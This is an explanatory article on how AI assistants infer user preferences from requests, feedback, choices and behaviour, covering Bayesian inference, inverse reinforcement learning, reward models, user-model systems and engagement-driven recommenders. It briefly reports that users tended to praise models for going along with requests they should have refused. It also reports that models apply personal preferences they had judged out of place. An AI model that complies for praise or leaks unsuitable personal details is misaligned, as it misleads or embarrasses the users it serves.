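# How AI assistants should infer and represent user preferences

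## What is a user preference, and what can an assistant see of it?

Most requests made to an AI assistant in ordinary language leave out much of what the user wants, so the assistant has to infer it. Researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1970s. In *User Modeling and User Profiling*, Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024) trace this research from programs that tried to recognise a speaker's goals in dialogue, through web shops and recommender systems (software that picks products, films or posts for each user), to neural networks that learn a description of each user from data. Current assistants run on language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it, and many also keep notes about a user between conversations.

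A woman might type "a quick dinner recipe" into an assistant in several situations that call for different answers. If she is cooking for a toddler, a good answer is soft, mild and low in salt. If friends are coming, "quick" probably means little work once they have arrived, and the dish should look as if it took some effort. If she is eating alone, the best answer might be very spicy noodles made in one pan.

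### What stands behind a request

A user's request is what she typed. Her goal is the outcome she is trying to bring about, which the request may state only in part. Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, use the example of a traveller who asks at a station when the next train to the airport departs. The traveller's communicative goal is to learn the time, and the task goal is to board the train. An answer can meet the communicative goal and still fail to help the traveller. If the traveller adds that the plane leaves at 5:15, and no train will get there by then, an attendant who only reads out the departure time answers the question but lets the traveller miss the flight.

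She also has standards she would not think to mention: ingredients an ordinary kitchen has, measurements she can use, and nothing a two-year-old could choke on. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's assistant Claude should behave, calls these background desiderata and gives the example of a programmer who presumably wants the code to stay in its current language. It also says Claude should read the request itself "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content changed. Suggesting any dish that takes under twenty minutes would be too literal a reading of the dinner request, and a weekly meal plan would be too liberal.

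A preference is a person's ranking of some outcomes or responses above others in a given situation. Some rankings last for years. Suppose a woman has always liked her food painfully hot. She still does on the evening she cooks for her son, but her own taste is no guide to what she should cook that evening. Her role, the capacity in which she is acting, has changed, and the new role brings its own goals and standards. As a parent or a host, she will serve dishes she would never make for herself. An assistant would be wrong to conclude from such an evening that she no longer likes chilli, because only her role has changed.

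A lot of AI research represents goals, intentions and preferences as a single quantity, called reward, for a system to maximise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this runs distinct things together. A goal can be a condition that either holds or does not (the child has eaten by half past six), and an intention can be a partly worked-out plan. They also call preference a "thin" concept, because a bare ordering of two options leaves out the reasons for it. An assistant that knows only that she ranked lentil soup above curry has little basis for judging a third dish. If it knows she ranked them that way because a toddler was eating, it can make a decent guess about the third dish and tell when the ranking will stop holding.

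### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is one a person reports when asked, while a revealed preference is one an observer infers from what the person does. Suppose the woman tells the assistant that she wants to eat more vegetables, then opens the macaroni cheese recipe four nights running. Neither her statement nor her behavior is automatically better evidence of what she prefers, because she may have been describing how she would like to eat, and may have opened the recipe because she had the ingredients.

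"Prefers" has several meanings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, and a judgement in its favour, all things considered. The woman may be disposed to choose the macaroni and enjoy it, but still judge that she should have had something else. An assistant that tries to satisfy "her preference" has to decide which of these to satisfy. She may also have no ranking until she sees some options, since people often construct preferences when they need them.

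Behaviour is also ambiguous in a way that more data cannot fix, because different preferences can produce the same choices. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, the obvious explanation is that they like apples more, but a shopper who cared only about making that exact sequence of purchases would behave identically. To rule out the implausible explanation, an observer needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always.

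### The signals an assistant receives

The table follows the dinner request through the kinds of evidence an assistant may get.

| Signal | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | "A quick dinner recipe" | What she wants right now, in her own words | Who is eating, why it must be quick, whatever she took for granted |
| Choice | She opens the lentil soup out of three suggestions | She picked it over the two others on the screen | Her reason, and how she ranks dishes nobody offered her |
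| Edit | She deletes the chilli and halves the salt | Precisely what she would change | Whether she would change it next time |
| Correction | "It has to be vegan" | A requirement the answer missed | Whether the requirement is hers or a guest's |
| Answer to a question | "Just me and my son" | Facts that might take weeks to infer from behaviour | Anything the question did not cover, or that she would rather not admit |
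| Stored history | A note from March that she loves very hot food | Patterns across many conversations | Whether the note was ever right, is still true, and matters tonight |

A request can prevent only the mistakes the user foresees, whereas feedback comes after the answer and responds to an actual mistake. *Feedback by Design* (2026) calls these prospective and retrospective signals, and notes that most of the usable feedback in chat logs consists of short retries and follow-ups.

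Users often react to an assistant's replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with GPT models. They counted as feedback any rephrased request, any complaint with or without a fix, any request for missing detail, and any praise. By that broad measure, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Praise was rare, so an assistant that relied on it would learn little, and some of what it learned would be misleading. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu, Zhang and Choi found on inspection that users tended to praise a model for going along with a request it should have refused.

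Users' corrections contain information that a model cannot easily supply for itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers that real users had complained about, both with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% when not. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%. The exact figures are unreliable because a language model did the scoring, and its scores on these real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. There is little doubt that the complaints helped, though, because the same gap appeared when the researchers planted known errors, where the scoring agreed well with people.

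A correction can reflect what one user wants rather than a flaw that would matter to most people. In data from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, which most people asking for pasta don't need. The researchers used a model to sort real feedback by whether it held a usable lesson for everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% of it did. They wanted that feedback to train better models. An assistant trying to learn about one user needs the personal remarks in the rest, which are mixed in with remarks that contain nothing to act on. Even then, it can't tell from "it should be vegan" whether the user is vegan or is cooking for a vegan guest.

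### From signals to a guess

None of these signals is enough on its own to show what a user prefers, so an assistant has to combine them. The standard terms for doing this come from probability theory. The prior is how likely each explanation was before a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is how likely it is afterwards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 100 people who ask for a quick dinner recipe at half past five, 50 are cooking for themselves, 30 for a small child and 20 for guests. These proportions are the prior. The woman then adds "nothing spicy, please". Perhaps 5 of the 50 solo cooks would add that, along with 20 of the 30 parents and 5 of the 20 hosts. Of those 30 people, 20 are cooking for a child, so the assistant's probability that she is doing so rises from 30% to about 67%. This posterior becomes the prior for whatever she types next. There is still a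 one-in-three chance that no child is involved, so the assistant has reason to suggest a dish that would also suit adults, or to ask.

Evidence can also rule out an explanation. Kass and Finin imagine a student who asks an adviser whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester. The student may want that course with that professor, the course with anyone, or any course with Smith, and the most helpful reply is different for each. If the student's record shows that they have already taken Expert Systems, only the last possibility remains, which the adviser could not have worked out from the question alone.

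The method's weak point is its list of explanations. If the woman is cooking for a father who is just out of hospital, but "cooking for a sick parent" was never on the list, no evidence will raise its probability, and the assistant will instead become more confident in the toddler explanation.

### What the assistant holds about a user

A user model is whatever a system holds about a user that changes how it treats that user. Kass and Finin define it more narrowly, as a store of explicit assumptions about the user, which suited the programs of the 1980s. We now need the broader definition because some of what a language model holds about a person is not explicit anywhere. Kass and Finin also distinguish short-term models, which a system discards when the conversation ends, from long-term ones. The fact that the woman is in a hurry tonight belongs in a short-term model, and a nut allergy belongs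 in a long-term one.

User models commonly take one of three forms. The first is a user vector, a list of numbers that represents a person's tastes, which a recommender system compares with similar lists for items. The second is a set of written statements, such as "cooks for a two-year-old on weekdays", stored in the assistant's memory, the information about a user that it brings into later conversations. The third is a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation, which can encode facts about the user that nobody wrote down.

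### Inferring, representing and deciding

To make good use of a preference, an assistant has to infer it, represent it, and decide whether to use it now. It can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right. It might wrongly infer from "nothing spicy" that the woman has a child, when she actually has guests. It might correctly work out that she wants mild food when her son is eating, but store "dislikes spicy food", losing the condition. Or it might have an accurate note that she loves chilli and apply it to her toddler's dinner.

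Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, tested whether models could infer a user's wishes separately from whether they could act on them. They wrote histories of eight conversations in which a simulated user's wishes depended on the situation. For instance, a researcher might want a paper to stress classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. A model had to work out which wish applied to a new request and, separately, answer the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten models at inference, scored 55.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious details. It scored 76.3 when it saw only the relevant conversations, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right evidence. Its answers rated 7.2 out of 10 for fit with the user's wish, and 9.6 when the researchers told it what the wish was. These models are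 several generations old and the scores will have changed, so the useful result is the gap between inferring a wish and acting on one.

The same experiment gives some evidence on how to represent preferences. When models worked from summaries of the earlier conversations instead of the full text, the weakest model, Mistral 7B, gained 13 points at inference, while the reasoning models did slightly worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that a summary helps a weak model extract the preference but leaves a strong one with less detail. A note in an assistant's memory is also such a summary, and the detail most worth keeping is often the condition under which the preference applies, such as "when her son is eating."

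*CUPID* may make acting on a known preference look easier than it is, because Kim and colleagues always gave models the right preference for the request. They did not test whether a model would leave a true preference unused when it didn't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives models three options: ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. For the woman who loves chilli, these might lead to a plain stew for the toddler, a mild curry with chilli oil on the side for guests, and the fiery noodles when she is alone.

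*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests almost exactly this case. One simulated user thinks only mouth-numbingly spicy food is worth ordering, and asks what to order at a noodle place. In one version the user has the bowl to themselves, and in the other they are sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. Given four candidate replies, Claude Opus 5 chose a suitable one in both situations for 66% of 1,227 such pairs. Models did far worse when they had to write the reply themselves. Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, its written replies followed the preference in both situations in 72% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

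A model can recognise that a preference is out of place and apply it anyway, which is one form of over-personalisation. One test in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) used formal messages to other people, where a user's favourite tone or nickname may not belong. When asked only to label each preference as "apply" or "suppress", Gemma-4-31B got 99% of the unsuitable ones right. When asked only to write the message, it used those same preferences so freely that its answers scored 9.4 out of 10 for leakage. The researchers could still read the correct label from the tested models' activations during the writing task, so the information was still present but the decision had changed. A smaller model, Ministral-3-8B, correctly suppressed 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write the message afterwards.

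## How can preferences be inferred from behaviour?

Noisy-rational choice is the standard name for the assumption that people usually, but not always, pick the better option. Its usual formula also makes them more reliable when one option is better by a lot:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × utility)

Utility is a number representing how much the person values an option. The probability that they choose an option is its exp(β × utility) divided by the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options. β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best.

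The formula gives the probability of a choice for someone whose preference we already know. The assistant needs the reverse, the probability of a preference given a choice. Bayes' rule, which also lay behind the posterior in the dinner example, supplies it:

P(preference | choice) = P(choice | preference) × P(preference) / P(choice)

### Inferring a preference from one flight

Suppose a traveller chooses a flight with a stop over a more expensive direct one. The assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses, "cares about price" and "cares about time". Under each hypothesis, the preferred flight has a utility of 2 and the other has a utility of 0.

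With β at 1, a traveller who cares about price takes the cheap flight with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and one who cares about time takes it with probability 0.12. Because the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the posterior probability of "cares about price" is also 0.88.

The same booking is weaker evidence about someone who books carelessly, perhaps on a phone while boarding a train. With β at 0.25, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so the posterior is only 0.62. The assistant would need four such bookings, each an independent choice, to be as confident as it is after one booking when β is 1. An assistant that assumes too high a β will become confident too early.

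If her employer's policy required the cheap flight, she would have booked it whatever she cared about. Both hypotheses then give the booking a probability of 1, and the posterior stays at 0.5. If the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance of such a policy, the posterior is 0.71. So the assistant needs to know what she could have chosen as well as what she chose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work by Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

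The formula is also ambiguous, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. An observer who sees only choices can't distinguish a strong preference acted on carelessly from a weak one acted on carefully.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Most behaviour is a series of actions, many of which make sense only because of where they lead. A traveller who gets up at four in the morning to catch a cheap flight probably doesn't enjoy getting up at four. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same kind of inference to such sequences. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the observer looks for one that would explain the whole sequence.

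In the noisy-rational version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where value takes the place of utility. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect later if they act well from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Getting up at four has a low immediate reward but a high value, so the observer can explain it without supposing that the traveller likes it. The person here acts as they normally would, whereas in assistance games they know that a machine is trying to learn their goals and can help it.

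Some applications don't need the true reward function. If engineers want a robot to copy an expert driver, any reward function that produces good driving will do. But an assistant that will act for someone in new situations needs the true one, or something close to it.

Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three reasons for this:

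- A person who gets the same reward whatever happens could behave in any way at all, so a constant reward fits everything.
- Rewards have no natural units. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same behaviour as scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- The situation may not have put the person's preferences to the test. If the cheap flight is also the faster one, taking it says nothing about whether the traveller cares more about price or time.

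Only the last of these matters in practice, and an observer can remove it by watching the person in other situations. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely can recover the reward, up to a choice of units, from a small number of them. An assistant can't choose its user's situations, but they vary anyway. The traveller will sometimes face a small price difference and a long delay, and sometimes the reverse. However, the proof assumes that she always acts optimally, which real people don't do.

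### Training a reward model on comparisons

Developers of language-model assistants apply the noisy-rational formula to people's judgements of responses. A person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The utilities come from a reward model, a neural network that takes a request and a response and outputs a score. With two options and β set to 1, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

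For each recorded comparison, the training program calculates how probable the person's choice was under the network's current scores. It then adjusts the network slightly to make that choice more probable. If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the adjustment is fairly large. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the adjustment is much smaller. After enough comparisons, the network can score responses that nobody has rated, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

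The comparisons usually come from many people, but the formula describes a single chooser, so disagreement between people shows up as inconsistency within one person. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a long one, and 70 of them always pick the short answer while 30 always pick the long one. The best fit scores the short answer about 0.85 higher, which gives it a 70% chance of being chosen. These scores describe someone who mildly prefers short answers and picks the long one three times in ten, although none of the 100 people chooses that way.

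If the group had split evenly, the best-fitting lead would be zero, the same as if nobody cared about length, even though everyone did. More comparisons from the same people would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. An assistant trained to maximise the score in the 70–30 case would learn to give everyone short answers, including the 30 people who never choose them. Avoiding this requires a score that depends on who is asking, for instance through a user vector.

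### When the observer does not know how rational a person is

So far the observer has assumed that people tend to choose what is better for them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could learn without this assumption. The paper models a person as a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

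They also make the task as easy as they can, by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, very different pairs fit. For a traveller who always books the cheapest flight, they include these:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant should book for her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Low prices | Picks what is best for her | The cheapest flight |
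| Anti-rational | High prices | Picks what is worst for her | The most expensive flight |
| No preferences | Nothing | Books cheap flights regardless | Any flight |

All three explanations predict every booking she will ever make, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. Any reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and books cheap flights. The noisy-rational formula has the same ambiguity, because multiplying both β and every utility by −1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

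Inferring the wrong reward function could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones like the anti-rational traveller. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The "no preferences" explanation is that description plus a reward function of zero, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

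A realistic account of a person must specify which of their actions are mistakes and how bad those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. These details make the realistic account longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

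"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that the degenerate explanations are short, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. It also argues that the realistic explanation is longer, but labels that step a conjecture. One could object that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics, where observations are split into laws and starting conditions and a preference for simple laws seems to work well. I don't think this objection shows that simplicity is enough to infer preferences, because it doesn't rule out the anti-rational explanation, in which a person always chooses what they least prefer.

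 Turning a realistic account of someone into its exact opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple.

An observer instead needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation could supply. One such assumption is that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share many of these assumptions, since we constantly judge each other's motives and often agree.

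Their poker example shows that such evidence might also come from the reasoning behind an action. Alice has a strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases but her reasoning differs, so an observer who could inspect that reasoning might be able to tell which motive she had. The observer would still have to make assumptions about what the steps in her reasoning mean.

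Language models learn from human writing about why people do things, so they pick up many assumptions about how choices relate to preferences. They are therefore unlikely to infer that a traveller wants the opposite of what he chooses, but less extreme ambiguities remain. If a student keeps asking an assistant to do her homework, she may just want it finished, or she may want to learn but be failing to make time for it. The assistant's inference depends on whether it treats her requests as a lapse.

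### People who discount the future inconsistently

One common departure from the standard model is in how people discount delayed rewards. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each step of delay. Behavioural research suggests that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. Here k sets how steep the discounting is, and each further step of delay removes a smaller fraction of the remaining value.

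Hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, can make people change their minds merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. With k = 1, a person at home values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they prefer it to doing nothing. Once they have the membership and exercise is the next step, they value the rest of the plan at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home.

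What the person does next depends on how they handle the conflict. A "naïve" person buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and never buys it, while a "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would struggle to explain why the naïve person pays for a membership and doesn't use it, and might conclude that they value owning the membership itself.

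A better model of the person would avoid that error, but Skalse and Abate prove that it isn't always enough to identify their preferences. Even with unlimited data and the right model of how the person discounts, an observer may be unable to distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour but imply different choices under exponential discounting. An assistant may therefore be unable to infer from the gym-goer's behaviour what they would want if they weighed the future consistently.

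The theorems concern behaviour in a single environment. They show that a rival reward function always exists under fairly broad conditions, but not how inaccurate it would typically be. They also cover only what an observer can infer from behaviour, whereas the gym-goer could tell the assistant that they wish they had stayed.

### Preferences inferred as sentences

Recent systems often use a language model to write down what a person seems to want, instead of fitting a reward function. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) does this for writing tasks. It drafts a text using the preferences it has inferred so far and compares the draft with what the user wrote. If they differ, the language model revises its list of preferences to explain the difference and tries again, up to three times for each example.

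The system also splits compound preferences into parts, such as "use emojis", and checks each part against the user's other writing. The language model scores each example from −2 (strongly contradicts the preference) to +2 (strongly confirms it), and the system drops preferences whose average is too low. The system did 41% better than an earlier method, CIPHER, in a test where GPT-4o simulated the users. Each simulated user followed a fixed list of preferences, so the test shows that the method can recover such a list when there is one, but real people may not have one.

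### General User Models

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, applied the idea to nearly everything a person does on a computer. A General User Model is a collection of sentences about someone, each with a confidence score. The system builds it in five steps:

1. **Observe.** Software takes screenshots as the user types and clicks, and a model that handles images and text transcribes the screen and describes what the user did.
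2. **Audit.** A language model checks the new material against what the system already holds about the user's privacy habits, and blocks anything they would not expect it to record, such as a bank password.
3. **Propose.** The language model writes an explanation of the behaviour, then a statement about the user. It rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and estimates how quickly the statement will go out of date.
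4. **Retrieve.** The system searches for earlier statements on the same subject, giving less weight to those that have probably gone stale.
5. **Revise.** The language model rewrites the old and new statements together and sets a new confidence.

In one example, the system starts with the statement that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. It then records the user sending ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting and generates a second statement, also with a confidence of 6. The revised statement, with a confidence of 10, is that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user.

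Shaikh and colleagues describe this kind of updating as loosely Bayesian, and the example shows how loosely it follows Bayes' rule. If each observation alone would move an even prior to 60%, two independent ones would move it to about 69%, well short of certainty. The confidence levels are the language model's estimates, and only testing can show whether they are accurate.

In the main test, 18 people each gave the system 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% of the sampled statements accurate. A simpler version that never retrieved or revised anything reached 74%, so the extra steps made little difference to accuracy. But when participants ranked the versions, they tended to prefer the full system's statements.

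The extra steps also improved the confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues evaluated these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version without retrieval, and participants judged every statement with a confidence of 10 to be accurate. However, assigning 76% confidence to every statement would have scored about 0.18, only slightly worse than the full system.

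Five other people then ran the system on their own computers for five days. They rated 79% of the sampled statements accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that comes from assigning 50% to every statement. Shaikh and colleagues found that the errors came from giving true statements too little confidence. This is safer than giving false statements too much confidence, but an assistant relying on those scores would withhold many correct inferences.

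One mistake the system made in the email test was to infer, with fairly high confidence, that someone was interested in the subject of a phishing email in their inbox. Receiving the email was no evidence of what the person wanted, because they hadn't chosen to receive it, just as the traveller hadn't chosen the flight that the employer's policy forced on them. Screens show many other things that people didn't choose, including adverts and other people's messages.

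### Behavior Latticing

Many statements in a General User Model describe what a person does, such as the field they work in. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim to infer why people do things, which faces the inversion problem of working back from behaviour to a state of mind. Their system starts from similar screen recordings and builds its inferences in layers.

The bottom layer consists of observations. In one example, a user called Amy asks ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretically grounded, then rejects the result as too pretentious. She also repeatedly edits its drafts to sound more like her. A language model groups observations that form a pattern or conflict with each other, and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. In Amy's case, it infers that she wants AI to speed up her writing but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice.

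An observation can support several insights or none. The system repeats the process on insights from different days to produce a top layer of broader ones. One broader insight about Amy is that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. The system records where each insight applies, in this case when presenting academic work, and links it to the supporting evidence.

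Zhao and colleagues first compared these insights with statements from a General User Model. Nine people gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights scored higher on depth, meaning whether a statement revealed something important about who the person was, with an average of 1.17 compared with −0.37 for the General User Model. They scored lower on accuracy, with an average of 1.30 compared with 1.72.

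The difference in depth is large and held up in every analysis. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the deeper insights are no less accurate, but the data don't establish this. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08 on one test and 0.04 on another, either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. These results are compatible with a real loss of accuracy, which would be unsurprising because a claim about someone's motives can be wrong in more ways than a claim about which website they use.

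It is also unclear what the depth ratings measure. People often accept vague descriptions of their personality as uniquely true of them, which helps explain the appeal of horoscopes. One participant thought an insight would have taken a therapist several meetings to reach. That may be right, but it would be useful to show people insights drawn from a stranger's screen and see whether they rated those lower.

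The second study tested whether insights make an assistant more helpful. Twelve other people recorded their screens for at least four days. The system built insights from the first three days and used the last to find tasks it could help with. Participants then rated 140 proposed actions across 35 tasks. Half the actions drew on the insights, and half only on information about the task. For someone writing a report, a system with insights might suggest splitting the work into small pieces with planned breaks, while one without insights might suggest an outline.

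On a scale from 1 to 7, the insight-based proposals scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, against 3.84 for the others. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. So people thought the insights helped with something beyond the task, apparently without making the proposals less useful for it. These were mostly ratings of proposals, though, and the study didn't track whether people's work or lives improved.

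The mistakes participants reported are at least as informative as the averages. The insights about one man described the time he spent cooking with friends as a problem because it competed with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was a problem. The recordings could show the competition, but the judgement that research was the goal and cooking the lapse was a normative assumption he didn't share. Another participant, who had recorded her screen during spring break, found that the insights described her only as she was that week.

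Studies this small can show that a method works for some people, and they can detect large differences, such as the one in depth. They are also good at revealing unexpected kinds of failure. They can't give reliable error rates, especially for people unlike their participants. Everyone in Zhao and colleagues' studies was a student or research assistant who already used language models regularly, and the five people who used the General User Model in their daily lives were acquaintances of its creators, or acquaintances of acquaintances. Small studies can also easily miss rare problems. A problem that affects one user in twenty would be absent from more than half of 12-person trials.

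## Does engagement show what users want?

A video site or social network records what millions of people click, watch and share, and trains its recommender system on those records to predict what each person will engage with next. It then puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

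Platforms use these signals partly because they are plentiful. A click requires no extra effort from the user and quickly shows whether a prediction was right, whereas satisfaction surveys produce orders of magnitude less data. Platforms also earn money from attention, so they have a reason to maximise engagement whether or not users benefit. But engagement can mislead even a platform that only wants to please its users.

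### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that learns its owner's tastes from what she eats and restocks itself. It never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods she likes. But she can't stop eating Doritos when they are in front of her, so she used to keep only a few small bags. The software predicts that she would eat more, so it orders larger bags. All of its predictions are correct, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

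In an inversion problem, the real goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour. Sonar poses a similar problem. A submarine's instruments record how long an echo takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water.

The noisy-rational formula can help infer preferences from behaviour, but it treats people's mistakes as random, so they tend to average out over many choices. The pantry owner consistently eats more snacks than she wishes she did. Recording another thousand snacks would improve the prediction of what she eats without showing that she wishes she ate less. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that modern algorithms are accurate but learn from behaviour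 shaped by psychological biases, so the problem isn't technological.

*The Inversion Problem* draws its main real-world evidence from an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers accounted for how much the content interested the user. In India, the researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. Yet when asked, users said they wanted to see both groups' posts about equally.

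The proposed explanation is that people scroll through a feed almost automatically, and are more biased when they do. People use "People You May Know", Facebook's friend-suggestion feature, more deliberately, and it didn't show the same pattern. The two features also differ in other ways, so a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender provides better evidence. In that experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

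### An impulsive and a reflective system

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a mathematical model of a person using a feed who has an impulsive system and a reflective one. After each item, the impulsive system reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to continue. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the impulsive system is likely to behave.

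Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while the person still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else they could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that they still want more.
- p is the chance that an item sets off the impulsive system, which the paper calls moreishness.

Once the person has had enough, further items are worth nothing to them and each one still costs W. On average they want 1/(1 − q) items, and then consume another p/(1 − p) before the reflective system gets a chance to leave. This gives:

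Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, they don't open the app, and both figures are zero.

Suppose a man watches short videos that are each worth 2 to him while he is interested, and his time is worth 1 per video. The table shows what happens as the platform changes his feed.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Net benefit |
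| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds his interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Hardest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0, as he stays away | 0 |

A platform would see the same 60% increase in viewing from either of the two feeds with eight-video sessions, even though one makes the man better off than he was with the original feed and the other removes more than half his benefit. If the platform kept making the videos harder to stop watching, his sessions would grow to ten videos and then he would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

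Moreishness isn't always bad, because videos that draw people in are often more enjoyable. When value and moreishness rise together, the user's benefit can grow at first and then fall. Engagement keeps growing throughout, so it doesn't show when the benefit starts to fall.

Engagement can also be a good guide under some conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising it works nearly as well as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, every kind of video is worth between 1.95 and 2.05, and the best possible feed leads to five-video sessions. The net benefit of that feed is about 5, and maximising engagement instead would reduce that benefit by at most about 0.7.

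When the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either create a stronger urge to keep consuming or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. For example, a series of ten instructional videos can hold people's interest for longer than one short video that would have been enough, while each video teaches them less.

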